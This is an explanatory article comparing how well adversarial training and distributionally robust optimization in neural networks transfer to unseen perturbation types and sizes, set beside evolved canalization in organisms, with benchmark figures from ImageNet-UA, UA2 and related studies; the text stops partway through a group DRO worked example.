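# Does robustness training protect only against the perturbations it used? Neural networks compared with evolved buffering in organisms

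## What does it mean to train, or to select, for robustness?

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working, or to keep its form, when its inputs or surroundings change. Engineers build it into neural networks by training them on disturbed examples. Natural selection can build it into organisms because individuals that develop normally despite heat, hunger or a harmful mutation tend to leave more offspring. Both processes involve a limited set of disturbances, either chosen by the engineer or encountered by the population. The question is how far the resulting protection extends to disturbances outside that set.

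In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained an image-recognition network on images with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. When they tested the network on uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, it did no better than guessing, although informal comparisons suggest that people find the two kinds of noise much alike.

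### Perturbations and threat models

A perturbation is a change to an input or to an environment. A perturbation type is a family of such changes, which Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, write as a set S of allowed changes to an input x. Pixel noise and rotation are different types of perturbation to an image, as heat and drought are for a plant. Perturbations of the same type can differ in size, and ε usually denotes the upper limit on size.

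For images, size usually means an Lp norm of the difference between the original picture and the altered one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula, in which vᵢ is the change to pixel i:

‖v‖ₚ = (Σᵢ |vᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

Three values of p recur in the literature:

- L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, as *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (2023) defines it. A few bright specks on a photograph make a small L1 change.
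- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance. A faint smudge, with many pixels slightly off, makes a small L2 change.
- L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel. A thin film of static over the whole picture makes a small L-infinity change.

The choice of norm affects which changes count as small. Take a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white. Turning one black pixel white is a change of size 1 in the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms. Lightening every pixel by 0.01 also has an L2 size of 1, but its L-infinity size is 0.01 and its L1 size is 100. An L-infinity limit of 0.03 therefore allows the overall lightening and excludes the single white pixel, while an L1 limit of 1 does the reverse.

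Other types of perturbation need a different measure of size. For elastic warping, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, replace each pixel's value with the value at a nearby point in the image. They limit the distance to that point, then smooth the displacements so that neighbouring pixels move together. A photograph warped in this way can be far from the original in every Lp norm and still look nearly the same.

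A threat model is the set of perturbations, by type and maximum size, that a system is meant to withstand. Security researchers use the term more broadly, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) also includes the attacker's goals and knowledge of the system. The paper judges a defence only against the robustness its designers claim. If they claim robustness to L2 changes of size up to 1.5, an attack with an L-infinity size of 0.1 does not disprove the claim, however useful the finding. Transfer is robustness gained against a type of perturbation that training did not include. By the paper's standard, a failure of transfer shows the limits of a method's protection rather than a fault in the method.

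Researchers define robustness within a norm limit, narrow as that is, mainly because the limit is precise enough to test. Carlini and colleagues concede that robustness within such a limit does not imply robustness to more realistic threats, but argue that a system that lacks the first will almost certainly lack the second. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a ball of fixed radius around an image defines a threat but is not a complete theory of which images look alike to people.

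### Training against the worst case

An adversarial example, in the terminology of the US standards agency NIST (2025), is an input that resembles an original sample but changes the model's prediction to suit an attacker. Adversarial training uses such examples as teaching material. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective in the form that most later work has kept:

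min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, x an input, y its correct label, δ a perturbation, and L the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. E is the average over the data. From the inside out, the formula describes finding the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss for each example, then choosing weights that make this worst-case loss small on average.

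Nobody can check every perturbation in S, so the inner part is a search. The standard method, projected gradient descent, goes as follows.

1. Start from a random point among the allowed versions of the picture.
2. Compute, for each pixel, whether making it lighter or darker would raise the loss.
3. Shift every pixel by a small fixed step in the harmful direction.
4. If the picture has left the allowed set, move it back to the nearest allowed point.
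5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then update the weights to lower the loss on the final picture, keeping its original label.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues altered the training pictures in seven steps of 2 brightness levels, within a limit of 8 levels out of 255. The resulting network correctly classified 87.3% of unaltered test pictures and 45.8% of those altered by a longer, 20-step search.

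A search can miss the true worst case, and much of the method's credibility depends on whether it does. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They inferred that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, and called projected gradient descent a "universal" adversary among such methods. "Universal" here refers only to different ways of searching the same set S, so a network that resists all of them may still fail on a picture outside S. The objective has no term for such pictures, so how the network handles them is a side effect of training.

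Even within S, the assurance of robustness is partly empirical. If the worst-case loss were zero, no allowed attack would succeed, but real networks do not reach zero, and NIST says many defences in this field are adopted because they appear to work in practice.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) takes its worst case over whole distributions of data. In the notation above, with Z for a labelled example, its objective is:

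min over θ of sup over P ∈ 𝒫 of E_P [ L(θ, Z) ]

The set 𝒫 is called the uncertainty set or, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024), the ambiguity set. That paper traces the approach to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Modern versions often define 𝒫 as all distributions within some distance of the training data.

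A set of distributions allows changes that a set of perturbations does not. Suppose that one training photograph in ten shows a night scene. 𝒫 may include a distribution in which half of them do, with the photographs themselves unchanged. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data in training and the data in use, and a limit on pixel noise cannot describe it. If 𝒫 contains exactly the distributions that result from altering each example within S, however, DRO reduces to adversarial training. With either objective, somebody has to decide what the set includes before training starts.

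### Selection for constancy

The nearest counterpart to robustness training in organisms is stabilizing selection, which is natural selection that favours an intermediate value of a trait. If flies with medium-sized wings leave the most offspring, a gene variant that keeps wings that size even in a hot summer can spread. Biologists call the buffering that evolves this way canalization.

The idea of canalization comes from the British developmental biologist Conrad Hal Waddington, who in *The Strategy of the Genes* (1957) pictured a developing organism as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. A nudge pushes the ball up the side of its valley, and the slope returns it to its course. Waddington distinguished this constancy in the path of development from physiological homeostasis, which holds a state such as body temperature steady. *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms*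 (Sato, 2018) recounts critics' complaints that the concept had no mathematical definition. A workable definition has since come into use, in which canalization appears as a fall in the variance of a trait without a shift in its mean.

Environmental canalization buffers a trait against differences in the environment, and genetic canalization buffers it against mutations and other genetic differences. Biologists measure the environmental kind by raising individuals of the same genotype in different environments, and the genetic kind by raising different genotypes in the same environment (Pertoldi, Bundgaard and colleagues, 2014, *The phenotypic variance gradient*).

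Variance is an imperfect measure of buffering because it tends to grow with the square of the mean. If warmth makes wings 10% shorter, their variance should fall by about 19% even if buffering stays the same. Pertoldi and colleagues compared wings from 840 fruit flies reared at 20, 25 and 30°C, and found that most traits departed from this expected scaling, in both directions. Comparing the raw variances would have been misleading about how buffering changed with temperature.

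Buffering also hides cryptic genetic variation, which consists of genetic differences that have a visible effect only in unusual conditions. Selection doesn't act on these differences while they have no effect, so they can accumulate. Paaby and Gibson (2016), in *Cryptic Genetic Variation in Evolutionary Developmental Genetics*, cite a study of genetic variants in nematode worms. The effect depended on temperature for 59% of the 308 variants that influence the activity of distant genes, and for 8% of the 188 that act on nearby genes.

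### Dose, type and new response

The word "robust" covers three abilities that evidence for one does not establish for the others.

One is tolerance of a larger dose of a familiar perturbation. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained copies of a network on CIFAR-10 at different values of ε and attacked each copy at every value. Three of their copies show the pattern (accuracy in percent):

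| Size used in training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 57.9 | 8.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 1/255 | 93.1 | 86.8 | 76.8 | 51.0 | 20.5 |
| 8/255 | 84.1 | 80.3 | 75.8 | 65.7 | 43.1 |

Training against perturbations of size 1/255 raises accuracy at 8/255 from zero to 20.5%, less than half of what training at 8/255 achieves. In this case, protection weakens gradually as perturbations grow. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues found that accuracy held up to the training limit of 0.3 and dropped sharply soon after. Some limit is unavoidable, because an attacker who may shift every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey that no classifier can identify.

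Robustness to a new type of perturbation is different from robustness to a stronger dose of the same type, but the two are easy to confuse because resisting a weak attack of a new type can look like successful transfer. Kang and colleagues therefore test each type over a range of sizes, from one so mild that training on it barely lowers ordinary accuracy to one that badly damages the network or confuses people. They found that training on stronger elastic warping improved accuracy against strong warping but reduced it against every other type they tried.

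Types of perturbation can overlap. No single pixel can change by more than the L2 size of the whole change, so a network that withstands every L-infinity perturbation up to 0.03 also withstands every L2 perturbation up to 0.03. This transfer is true by definition, so the informative tests use perturbations outside the overlap. Transfer has also been tested on text, and it need not be symmetrical. For models that score text, *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training on word swaps did not reliably help against inserted passages, but that in reward models, which score the answers of other models, training on insertions did help against swaps.

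The remaining ability is to produce a new and suitable response. Canalization and adversarial training both favor constancy, such as the same wing despite heat or the same label despite noise. But constancy is sometimes the wrong response, as when a colder climate calls for a thicker coat. Biologists call the capacity of one genotype to develop differently in different conditions plasticity, and Sato treats it as the opposite of canalization. Even plasticity often produces a predictable response rather than a new one. Paaby and Gibson define it by different but predictable forms, such as the castes of social insects. They use "lability" for the capacity to evolve rapidly, as the cichlid fish of Lake Malawi did when they evolved very different shapes within thousands of generations. A population can have that capacity even if each of its members copes badly with the change.

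### Two claims to test

One of the two claims behind the comparison between networks and organisms is that trained robustness in networks is mostly local, meaning that training helps most against the perturbations it used. The benefit shrinks as the test perturbations become less like those, and under this claim training can sometimes even make a network less robust. It would count against the claim if training gave substantial protection against a type of perturbation that does not overlap with those used in training, at sizes that make an ordinary network fail.

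For organisms, the claim that evolved buffering is local to the conditions a population has experienced is harder to test. An engineer can write down S, but a biologist has to infer which conditions a lineage met, how often, and whether they affected survival or reproduction. Buffering may also have another cause. Sato notes that some studies of gene networks treat canalization as an inevitable consequence of complex development. If those studies are right, organisms could be buffered against stresses that none of their ancestors met, and selection would explain only part of the buffering.

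## How much of adversarial training's protection carries over to other perturbation types?

In most studies of transfer in neural networks, researchers train a network on one type of perturbation and test it on another. They then compare it with an undefended network, which had only ordinary training, and with a specialist, which trained on the test perturbation. The network would match the specialist if its protection were fully general, and would do no better than the undefended network if its protection were fully local. Most results since 2018 lie between these extremes.

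### Networks and people on distorted pictures

The failure on salt-and-pepper noise came from a larger comparison, in which Geirhos and colleagues tested people and networks on twelve types of image distortion. Participants saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a burst of noise meant to limit further visual processing, and chose one of 16 categories such as dog, car or chair. Most experiments had five or six participants, and all the experiments together produced 82,880 trials. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs did about as well as people when the pictures lost or changed their colours. People did better on the other distortions, narrowly on low contrast and by wider margins on blur, rotation and uniform noise.

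The researchers then trained copies of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image network, on distorted pictures. A copy trained on one distortion far outperformed people on that distortion, so the architecture could handle it. On other distortions, the same copy did sometimes slightly better and sometimes worse than a network trained on undistorted pictures.

Training on a greater variety of distortions did not solve the problem. Two networks were trained on eight distortions at once, including one kind of noise but not another. They reached high accuracy on all eight, but only 11 to 14% on the omitted noise. Guessing gives about 6%, and a network trained specifically on that noise scores over 70%, so the broader training closed at most about an eighth of the gap.

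These networks were trained on random distortions, not ones found by searching for the worst case, so the experiment is better evidence about transfer in general than about adversarial training. Human vision has been exposed to many distortions, over a lifetime and during evolution, though to few of the exact ones in the test. The human data therefore show that broad robustness is possible, but not how people acquire it.

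### Thirty-two attacks

In 2019 Kang and colleagues applied the same design to adversarial training itself. They used five types of attack: L-infinity, L2, L1, elastic warping, and JPEG, which limits how much the numbers that encode a picture in the JPEG format can change. Each type came in six or seven sizes, for 32 attacks in all. They trained ResNet-50 networks against each type at a range of sizes, using 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, and then tested the networks against all 32 attacks.

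Training against elastic warping transferred poorly. The networks were more accurate against warping than against the other four types of attack, and as training got harder, accuracy against those types began to fall at size 4. The pattern held over a range of sizes, so an unlucky choice of test size cannot explain it. Kang and colleagues were not confident they had found the worst warps. If they had not, the networks are less robust to warping than they appear, but this would not change the losses against the other types.

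The choice of training attack also affected how well protection carried over to other perturbation types. Networks trained on L2 perturbations were slightly less accurate against L-infinity attacks than networks trained on L-infinity, but did better against every other type. This was awkward for the field, because most research on adversarial robustness used L-infinity attacks for both training and testing.

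### A score for unforeseen attacks

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-UA, a benchmark of attacks that a defence may not use in training. It gives a single figure for how much protection carries over, which a grid of 32 attacks does not. The figures in this subsection and the next come from the paper's early version. A 2023 revision has different attacks and scores.

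Its basic score is Unforeseen Attack Robustness, or UAR. For an attack A and a network M, it is:

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)]

Acc is the accuracy of M under attack A at a given size. ATA is the accuracy that adversarial training against A achieves at that size. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a score near 100 means the network does about as well as a defence designed with prior knowledge of the attack.

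The division corrects for differences in difficulty between attacks. At the largest of the six sizes, the specialist classifies 1.1% of pictures correctly under the JPEG attack and 64.7% under an attack that adds fog. Raw accuracy would make every network look strong against fog and very weak against JPEG.

The summary score, mUAR, is the mean UAR over six held-out attacks, meaning attacks that the training did not use:

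mUAR(M) = (1/6) × [UAR(L1, M) + UAR(elastic, M) + UAR(JPEG, M) + UAR(fog, M) + UAR(snow, M) + UAR(Gabor, M)]

The Gabor attack covers the picture with a striped texture. The fog, snow and Gabor attacks search over the settings of the synthetic weather or texture instead of changing pixels one by one.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 on the 100-class subset of ImageNet. Sizes are on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

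| Training | Accuracy without attack (%) | UAR, L-infinity | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, size 8 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, size 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, size 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, size 1200 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| L2, size 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
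| L2, size 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

A UAR gives a network's average accuracy as a percentage of the specialists' average. The specialists average about 60.5% across the six L-infinity sizes, so a UAR of 89.1 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 54%, and the undefended network's UAR of 7.3 to about 4%.

### Partial transfer, and its decline

A rough measure of transfer is the gain on the held-out attacks divided by the gain on the attack used in training. For L-infinity training at size 16:

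(37.5 − 14.0) / (89.1 − 7.3) = 23.5 / 81.8 ≈ 29%

For L2 training at size 2400, the same calculation gives 36.7 / 71.3, or about 51%. The share for L-infinity falls steadily as the training perturbations get larger, from about 44% at size 4 to 37% at size 8 and 22% at size 32. For L2 it stays at about half throughout.

Transfer is therefore partial. L2 training substantially raised scores against every held-out attack except fog. Scores rose even against elastic warping, snow and Gabor noise, which have very little in common with a small L2 change. This contradicts the strict claim that training protects only against the perturbation type it used, but fits a graded version in which protection is weaker against less similar types. L2 training at size 2400 raised the L-infinity score by 72.3 points, as much as it raised the L2 score, and raised scores against the six less similar attacks by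 about half as much on average.

Training against larger perturbations can weaken protection against other types. With L-infinity training, mUAR, which measures protection against held-out attacks, was 42.3 at size 4 and 42.2 at size 8, then fell to 37.5 at size 16 and 31.8 at size 32. The L-infinity score still rose between sizes 8 and 16, so a team that tested only on L-infinity would have recorded an improvement while protection against the held-out attacks shrank. OpenAI reported a similar case for one pair of attacks, in which hardening against L-infinity at first improved robustness to L1 as well, then began to reverse that gain.

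Lost accuracy on ordinary pictures can explain at most part of the drop in mUAR, although a network that misclassifies more ordinary pictures does tend to misclassify more altered ones too. Raising the perturbation size in L2 training from 2400 to 4800 lowered ordinary accuracy by 8.5 points but mUAR by only 0.2. Raising it in L-infinity training from 16 to 32 lowered ordinary accuracy by only 3.7 points but mUAR by 5.7. The harder L-infinity training appears to fit the network to L-infinity attacks in particular.

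"Hurts robustness" is easy to misread here. Even the network trained at size 32 has an mUAR more than twice that of the undefended network. Elastic training shows the same thing:

| Training | UAR, elastic | UAR, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Elastic, size 2 | 68 | 37 |
| Elastic, size 4 | 81 | 36 |
| Elastic, size 8 | 91 | 31 |

Harder elastic training lowers the L-infinity score to 31, still well above the undefended network's 7.3, so the network loses only part of an earlier gain. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments with random distortions, however, some trained networks did worse than a network with no distortion training.

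The ratio is rough, so a difference between 22% and 51% is probably meaningful, but one between 48% and 52% probably isn't. It divides an average over six attacks by a score on one, so a different choice of held-out attacks would change it, and including more attacks like fog would probably lower it. Mild attacks also count for more than severe ones, because UAR adds up accuracies, which are highest at small attack sizes. For example, the two smallest L-infinity sizes make up 46% of the denominator in that attack's UAR. Some of the measured transfer may also reflect overlap between the trained perturbations and the held-out L1 set.

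An obvious response is to train on more than one perturbation type. Kaufmann and colleagues attacked each training picture with both L-infinity and L2 perturbations and updated the network on whichever version gave the higher loss. This doubled the computation but raised the best mUAR only from 50.7 to 50.9, because L2 training already protected well against L-infinity attacks. Combining L-infinity with elastic warping produced a compromise. None of the three joint networks matched even the mildest elastic specialist in the table above on warping, though two scored 68 or 69 on L-infinity. Some of this loss may be unavoidable, because certain types of robustness provably conflict.

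### The 2023 revision

For the revision, Kaufmann and colleagues wrote eighteen new attacks and adapted the elastic one, then chose eight of the nineteen as the core of the benchmark. The new score, UA2, is the plain average of a network's accuracy under the eight:

UA2(M) = (1/8) × Σ Acc(A, ε_A, M), summed over the eight core attacks A

Each attack has one size, ε_A, and a study with human participants checked that the pictures keep their meaning at that size. UA2 does not divide by a specialist's accuracy, so it cannot be compared with mUAR. The networks here also sort pictures into all 1,000 ImageNet classes, which is harder than sorting them into 100.

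| Accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) | Ordinary training | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, size 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 76.1 | 54.5 | 56.1 |
| L-infinity attack, 4/255 | 0.0 | 38.9 | 34.1 |
| JPEG | 0.0 | 6.9 | 39.7 |
| Elastic | 4.4 | 11.8 | 11.9 |
| Wood (rings like wood grain) | 6.3 | 23.9 | 19.4 |
| Glitch (shifted colour bands) | 0.4 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| Kaleidoscope (coloured polygons) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
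| Pixel (coarse blocks) | 0.3 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.1 | 15.6 | 15.4 |
| Gabor | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| UA2 | 1.6 | 10.0 | 13.9 |

Some protection again carries over, but it is much smaller and varies by attack. L-infinity training adds 38.9 points against an L-infinity attack and an average of 8.4 points against the eight new attacks. It adds more than 13 points against wood, glitch and snow, but less than one point against kaleidoscope and Gabor.

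Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline because of its higher UA2. In this pair of networks, that advantage comes entirely from JPEG. Across the other seven attacks, the L2 network averages 10.2% and the L-infinity network 10.4%. The earlier grid of 32 attacks supports L2 training more broadly, but on the newer attacks the case for it is weaker than the averages suggest.

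The revision's results leave open whether training against larger perturbations eventually reduces transfer. UA2 rose with every increase in training perturbation size, from 6.4 at 2/255 to 10.0 at 8/255 for L-infinity. But that series ended at 8/255, and the clear losses in the early version came at 16/255 and 32/255. The L2 series was also too short to test this. Its largest size, 5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, is about 1,275 on the early version's scale of 0 to 255, where mUAR was still rising at 1200.

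The revision also includes larger and more modern networks. ConvNeXt-base, a convolutional network with L-infinity training at 4/255, scored 58.0% against L-infinity attacks and 22.3 on UA2. An 89-million-parameter ConvNeXt without adversarial training scored 9.7 on UA2. The 12.6-point gain is larger than ResNet-50's but only about a fifth of the gain against L-infinity attacks. The highest UA2 in the main comparison, 27.7, belonged to DINOv2, a large vision model that learned from unlabelled pictures without adversarial training and scored 15.3% against L-infinity attacks. Another large network scored 19.2 on UA2 and zero against L-infinity. Robustness to unforeseen attacks can evidently come from something other than adversarial training, though even the best of these networks misclassifies nearly three in four pictures under such attacks.

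### Why one test size can mislead

Networks lose accuracy at different rates as perturbations grow. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs but delays the steep decline. When accuracy is plotted against perturbation size, the curves for two networks often cross, so their ranking in a test at a single size depends on whether that size falls before or after the crossing.

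Hou and Liu provide an example from CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, a much wider network than the ResNet-18 they used for most of their experiments:

| Size used in training | Test at 2/255 | Test at 4/255 | Test at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 78.7 | 50.2 | 14.1 |
| 8/255 | 78.1 | 68.2 | 45.1 |

A test at 2/255 would rank the first network slightly ahead. At 8/255 the second is more than three times as accurate.

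Attack sizes are also hard to compare between types, because 4 pixels of warping and 4 brightness levels have no common scale. Kang and colleagues showed how this can distort results by deliberately keeping only a subset of their own, in which the sizes were harsher for some types than for others. L1 and elastic attacks then looked stronger than they did in the full grid. They therefore drew only conclusions that hold however attack strength grows with size. UA2 has the same problem to some extent, because the benchmark defines a low, a medium and a high size for each attack, but the headline score uses only the medium one.

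Researchers have found similar reversals outside adversarial attacks. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think under Different Degrees of Distribution Shifts* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another under a distribution shift can disappear when the shift gets slightly stronger. CLIP models, which are large models pretrained on captioned pictures, could lose more performance than models trained from scratch, even under a very mild shift, if that kind of shift was rare in their training data. However, adapting the CLIP models to that shift improved their robustness in general.

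### Newer measurements across types

In larger surveys, protection also weakens under unfamiliar conditions. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, ran about 60,700 evaluations on 706 adversarially robust models, using 23 shifts in the data and six types of attack that the models had not trained on. Average losses of robustness under shift ranged from 18% to 31%. Under many of the unfamiliar conditions, a model's robustness rose roughly linearly with its robustness under familiar ones.

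That relation makes progress on familiar attacks look more useful than the ImageNet-UA results might suggest. But the models in such a survey differ in size, data and training method, so some may do better against all perturbation types for reasons unrelated to the strength of their adversarial training. The linear trend is therefore compatible with the decline that appears when one network trains on increasingly large L-infinity perturbations.

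*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) held the training attack fixed and varied the network. It took 40 pretrained networks of 5 to 90 million parameters and fine-tuned them (continued their training on a new task) against L-infinity perturbations of size 4/255. It then tested them on ordinary pictures, on L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks, and on a set of common corruptions such as blur, snow and compression. With two training objectives, three ways of fine-tuning and six datasets, this came to 7,200 measurements.

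On two of the six datasets, one of object photographs and one of satellite images, the best network exceeded 80% accuracy in all five tests, which is high for the field. Three of those tests used perturbations that were not used in fine-tuning. This result does not contradict the low UA2 scores, because the datasets differ from ImageNet and the attacks are closer to L-infinity than wood grain or kaleidoscope patterns are.

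The researchers also asked whether the networks that do best in one test do best in the others. They ranked the networks in each test and averaged the strength of the correlations between rankings, where 1 means a perfect match. The average was 0.850 for the largest networks (80 to 90 million parameters), 0.681 for medium ones and 0.611 for small ones. Robustness therefore looks less like a collection of separate skills and more like a single general quality as networks get larger.

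This measure is limited evidence of transfer. It uses the absolute value of each correlation, so a strict trade-off between two types would count the same as perfect agreement. It also compares fine-tuned networks only with one another, not with undefended ones. A high correlation shows that the same networks do best on both types, which could reflect better pretraining as much as protection spreading from L-infinity. The networks' 90 million parameters is also small by 2026 standards.

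*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, and also fine-tuned ResNet50 models against geometric masks laid over the picture. The protection extended to masks with a different structure but not to masks with different colours. The fine-tuning therefore protected against only part of what a designer could reasonably list in a threat model as one type, "geometric masks". In the comparison across datasets, some models trained on smaller, carefully selected datasets were more robust than models trained on far more images.

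### Newer measurements across sizes

Hou and Liu also found poor transfer between perturbation sizes of the same type on two datasets other than CIFAR-10. The best network at each test size was again nearly always the one trained at that size. They repeated the experiment with the wider network, which lets us check whether more capacity helps. All the figures below are percentage accuracies under attack at 8/255.

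| Dataset | ResNet-18, trained at 1/255 | ResNet-18, trained at 8/255 | WideResNet, trained at 1/255 | WideResNet, trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20.5 | 43.1 | 14.1 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5.1 | 20.1 | 4.4 | 23.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 7.2 | 36.8 | 3.5 | 39.6 |

On all three datasets, the wider network resists perturbations of the size used in training better than the narrower one, but does worse when trained on small perturbations and tested on large ones. This suggests that extra capacity improves protection at the training size but not at larger sizes. Two architectures are too few to establish a general rule, and both are small.

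Adversarial training showed a similar limit in a text classifier, where training on small perturbations did little against large ones. Hou and Liu trained BERT, a language model, to sort news articles while an attack replaced words with others of similar meaning. The size of the perturbation is how far in meaning a replacement may be from the original word. Against attacks at the loosest threshold, 0.9, a classifier without adversarial training was right 7.9% of the time. Training at thresholds of 0.1 and 0.3 left accuracy at 7.0% and 8.2%, while training at 0.9 raised it to 23.3%. Training on large perturbations did help against smaller ones. Against attacks at 0.3, the classifier trained at 0.9 scored 50.2%, compared with 45.9% for the one trained at 0.3.

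Training on a mixture of sizes is a partial remedy. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a network trained on randomly chosen sizes averaged 71.2% over the five test sizes, compared with 69.8% for the network trained only at 8/255. Hou and Liu also gave the network the expected attack size as an extra input, which adjusts its internal signals. This version averaged 74.7%. It also beat every fixed-size network at sizes that none of them had trained on, scoring 57.6% at 6/255 against 54.5% for the best of the others.

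In practice, nobody is likely to know the size of an attack beforehand. When the input was fixed at 8/255 for every test, the average fell only to 73.1%, so the method does not depend heavily on a correct guess. It was less successful on harder data. On Tiny-ImageNet, with the wider network, it scored 21.8% at 8/255, a size included in its training, while the specialist scored 39.6%.

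## Does distributionally robust optimization protect against shifts outside its uncertainty set?

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimises a model's worst-case loss over the distributions in an uncertainty set 𝒫. This worst-case loss is an upper limit on the model's average loss if the data it meets in use follow any distribution in 𝒫. The theory gives no limit for distributions outside 𝒫, so only testing can show whether any protection extends to them. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how the designer defines 𝒫, and the usual choices cover quite different shifts.

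### What the common sets contain

Let P₀ be the distribution of the training data. A divergence ball contains the distributions that reweighting can make from P₀ without departing from it too far. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) writes it in terms of a weight w(z) for each example z:

𝒫 = { w·P₀ : w ≥ 0, E[w] = 1, E[f(w)] ≤ κ }

The averages E are over the training data, f is a convex function that fixes the type of divergence, and κ is the radius. Choosing f(w) = w log w gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the earlier photo collection, one picture in ten shows a night scene. To make night scenes half of the total, each night photo needs a weight of 5 and each day photo a weight of 5/9. The average of w log w is then 0.51, so a ball of radius 0.6 contains this shift and a ball of radius 0.4 doesn't. If the collection has no snow scenes, no ball contains a shift that adds them, however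 large its radius.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) replaces the limit on the average with a cap on every weight:

𝒫 = { w·P₀ : E[w] = 1, 0 ≤ w(z) ≤ 1/α for every z }

With 1,000 examples and α = 0.1, no example can have more than ten times its original weight, and the worst case is the average loss on the 100 hardest examples. The uncertainty set covers every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the data, whether or not the subgroup is labelled. Like a divergence ball, it contains only reweightings of the training data.

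A Wasserstein ball allows the examples themselves to change:

𝒫 = { P : W(P, P₀) ≤ ε }, where W(P, P₀) = min over π of E₍z,z′₎∼π [ c(z, z′) ]

Here c(z, z′) is the cost of moving an example from z to z′, and π is a plan for turning one distribution into the other, so W is the average cost of the cheapest plan. For neural networks this worst case is usually too hard to compute. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, use an established substitute that charges for distance at a rate λ:

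E over z of [ max over z′ of L(θ, z′) − λ·c(z, z′) ]

The inner search changes each training example to increase its loss, much as adversarial training does. But adversarial training limits how far each example can move, whereas ε limits the average distance, so a few examples can move far if the rest stay where they are. A small Wasserstein ball can contain slightly blurred photographs and still exclude the night-scene shift, because turning four photographs in ten from day to night requires large pixel changes. According to *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026), a small radius may leave the real target outside the set, while a large one makes training more conservative.

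Group DRO needs a group label for every training example. Its set is every mixture of the labelled groups, and the worst mixture is always a single group, because an average of group losses cannot exceed the largest of them:

𝒫 = { Σ q_g P_g : q_g ≥ 0, Σ q_g = 1 }, so that sup over P ∈ 𝒫 of E_P[L] = max over g of E_{P_g}[L]

P_g is the distribution of group g, and q_g is its share. The shares can change by any amount, so a group that forms 1% of the training data can form all of the test data, but each P_g must stay the same.

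### Two labelled groups and one without a label

Suppose a network identifies animals in photographs, and a setting θ between 0 and 1 controls how far it relies on an animal's outline instead of its colour. Clear daylight photos make up 70% of the data and night photos 10%. The remaining 20% show animals half hidden by tall grass, and nobody has labelled these as a group. Let the losses be:

- Daylight: 0.2 + 0.4θ
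- Night: 0.8 − 0.4θ
- Grass: 0.3 + 0.6θ

Ordinary training minimises the average over all photos, which is lowest at θ = 0. Night photos then have a loss of 0.8.

Group DRO uses only the two labelled groups, daylight and night, which start with weights of 87.5% and 12.5%, in proportion to their size. A common update rule multiplies each group's weight by e^(step size × loss), with a step size of 1 here, then rescales the weights to add up to one. Over four updates, the night group's weight rises to 21%, 32%, 46% and then 61%. Once it passes 50%, a higher θ lowers the weighted loss, so the network begins to rely more on outlines. The higher of the two groups' losses is smallest at θ = 0.75, where both are 0.5.

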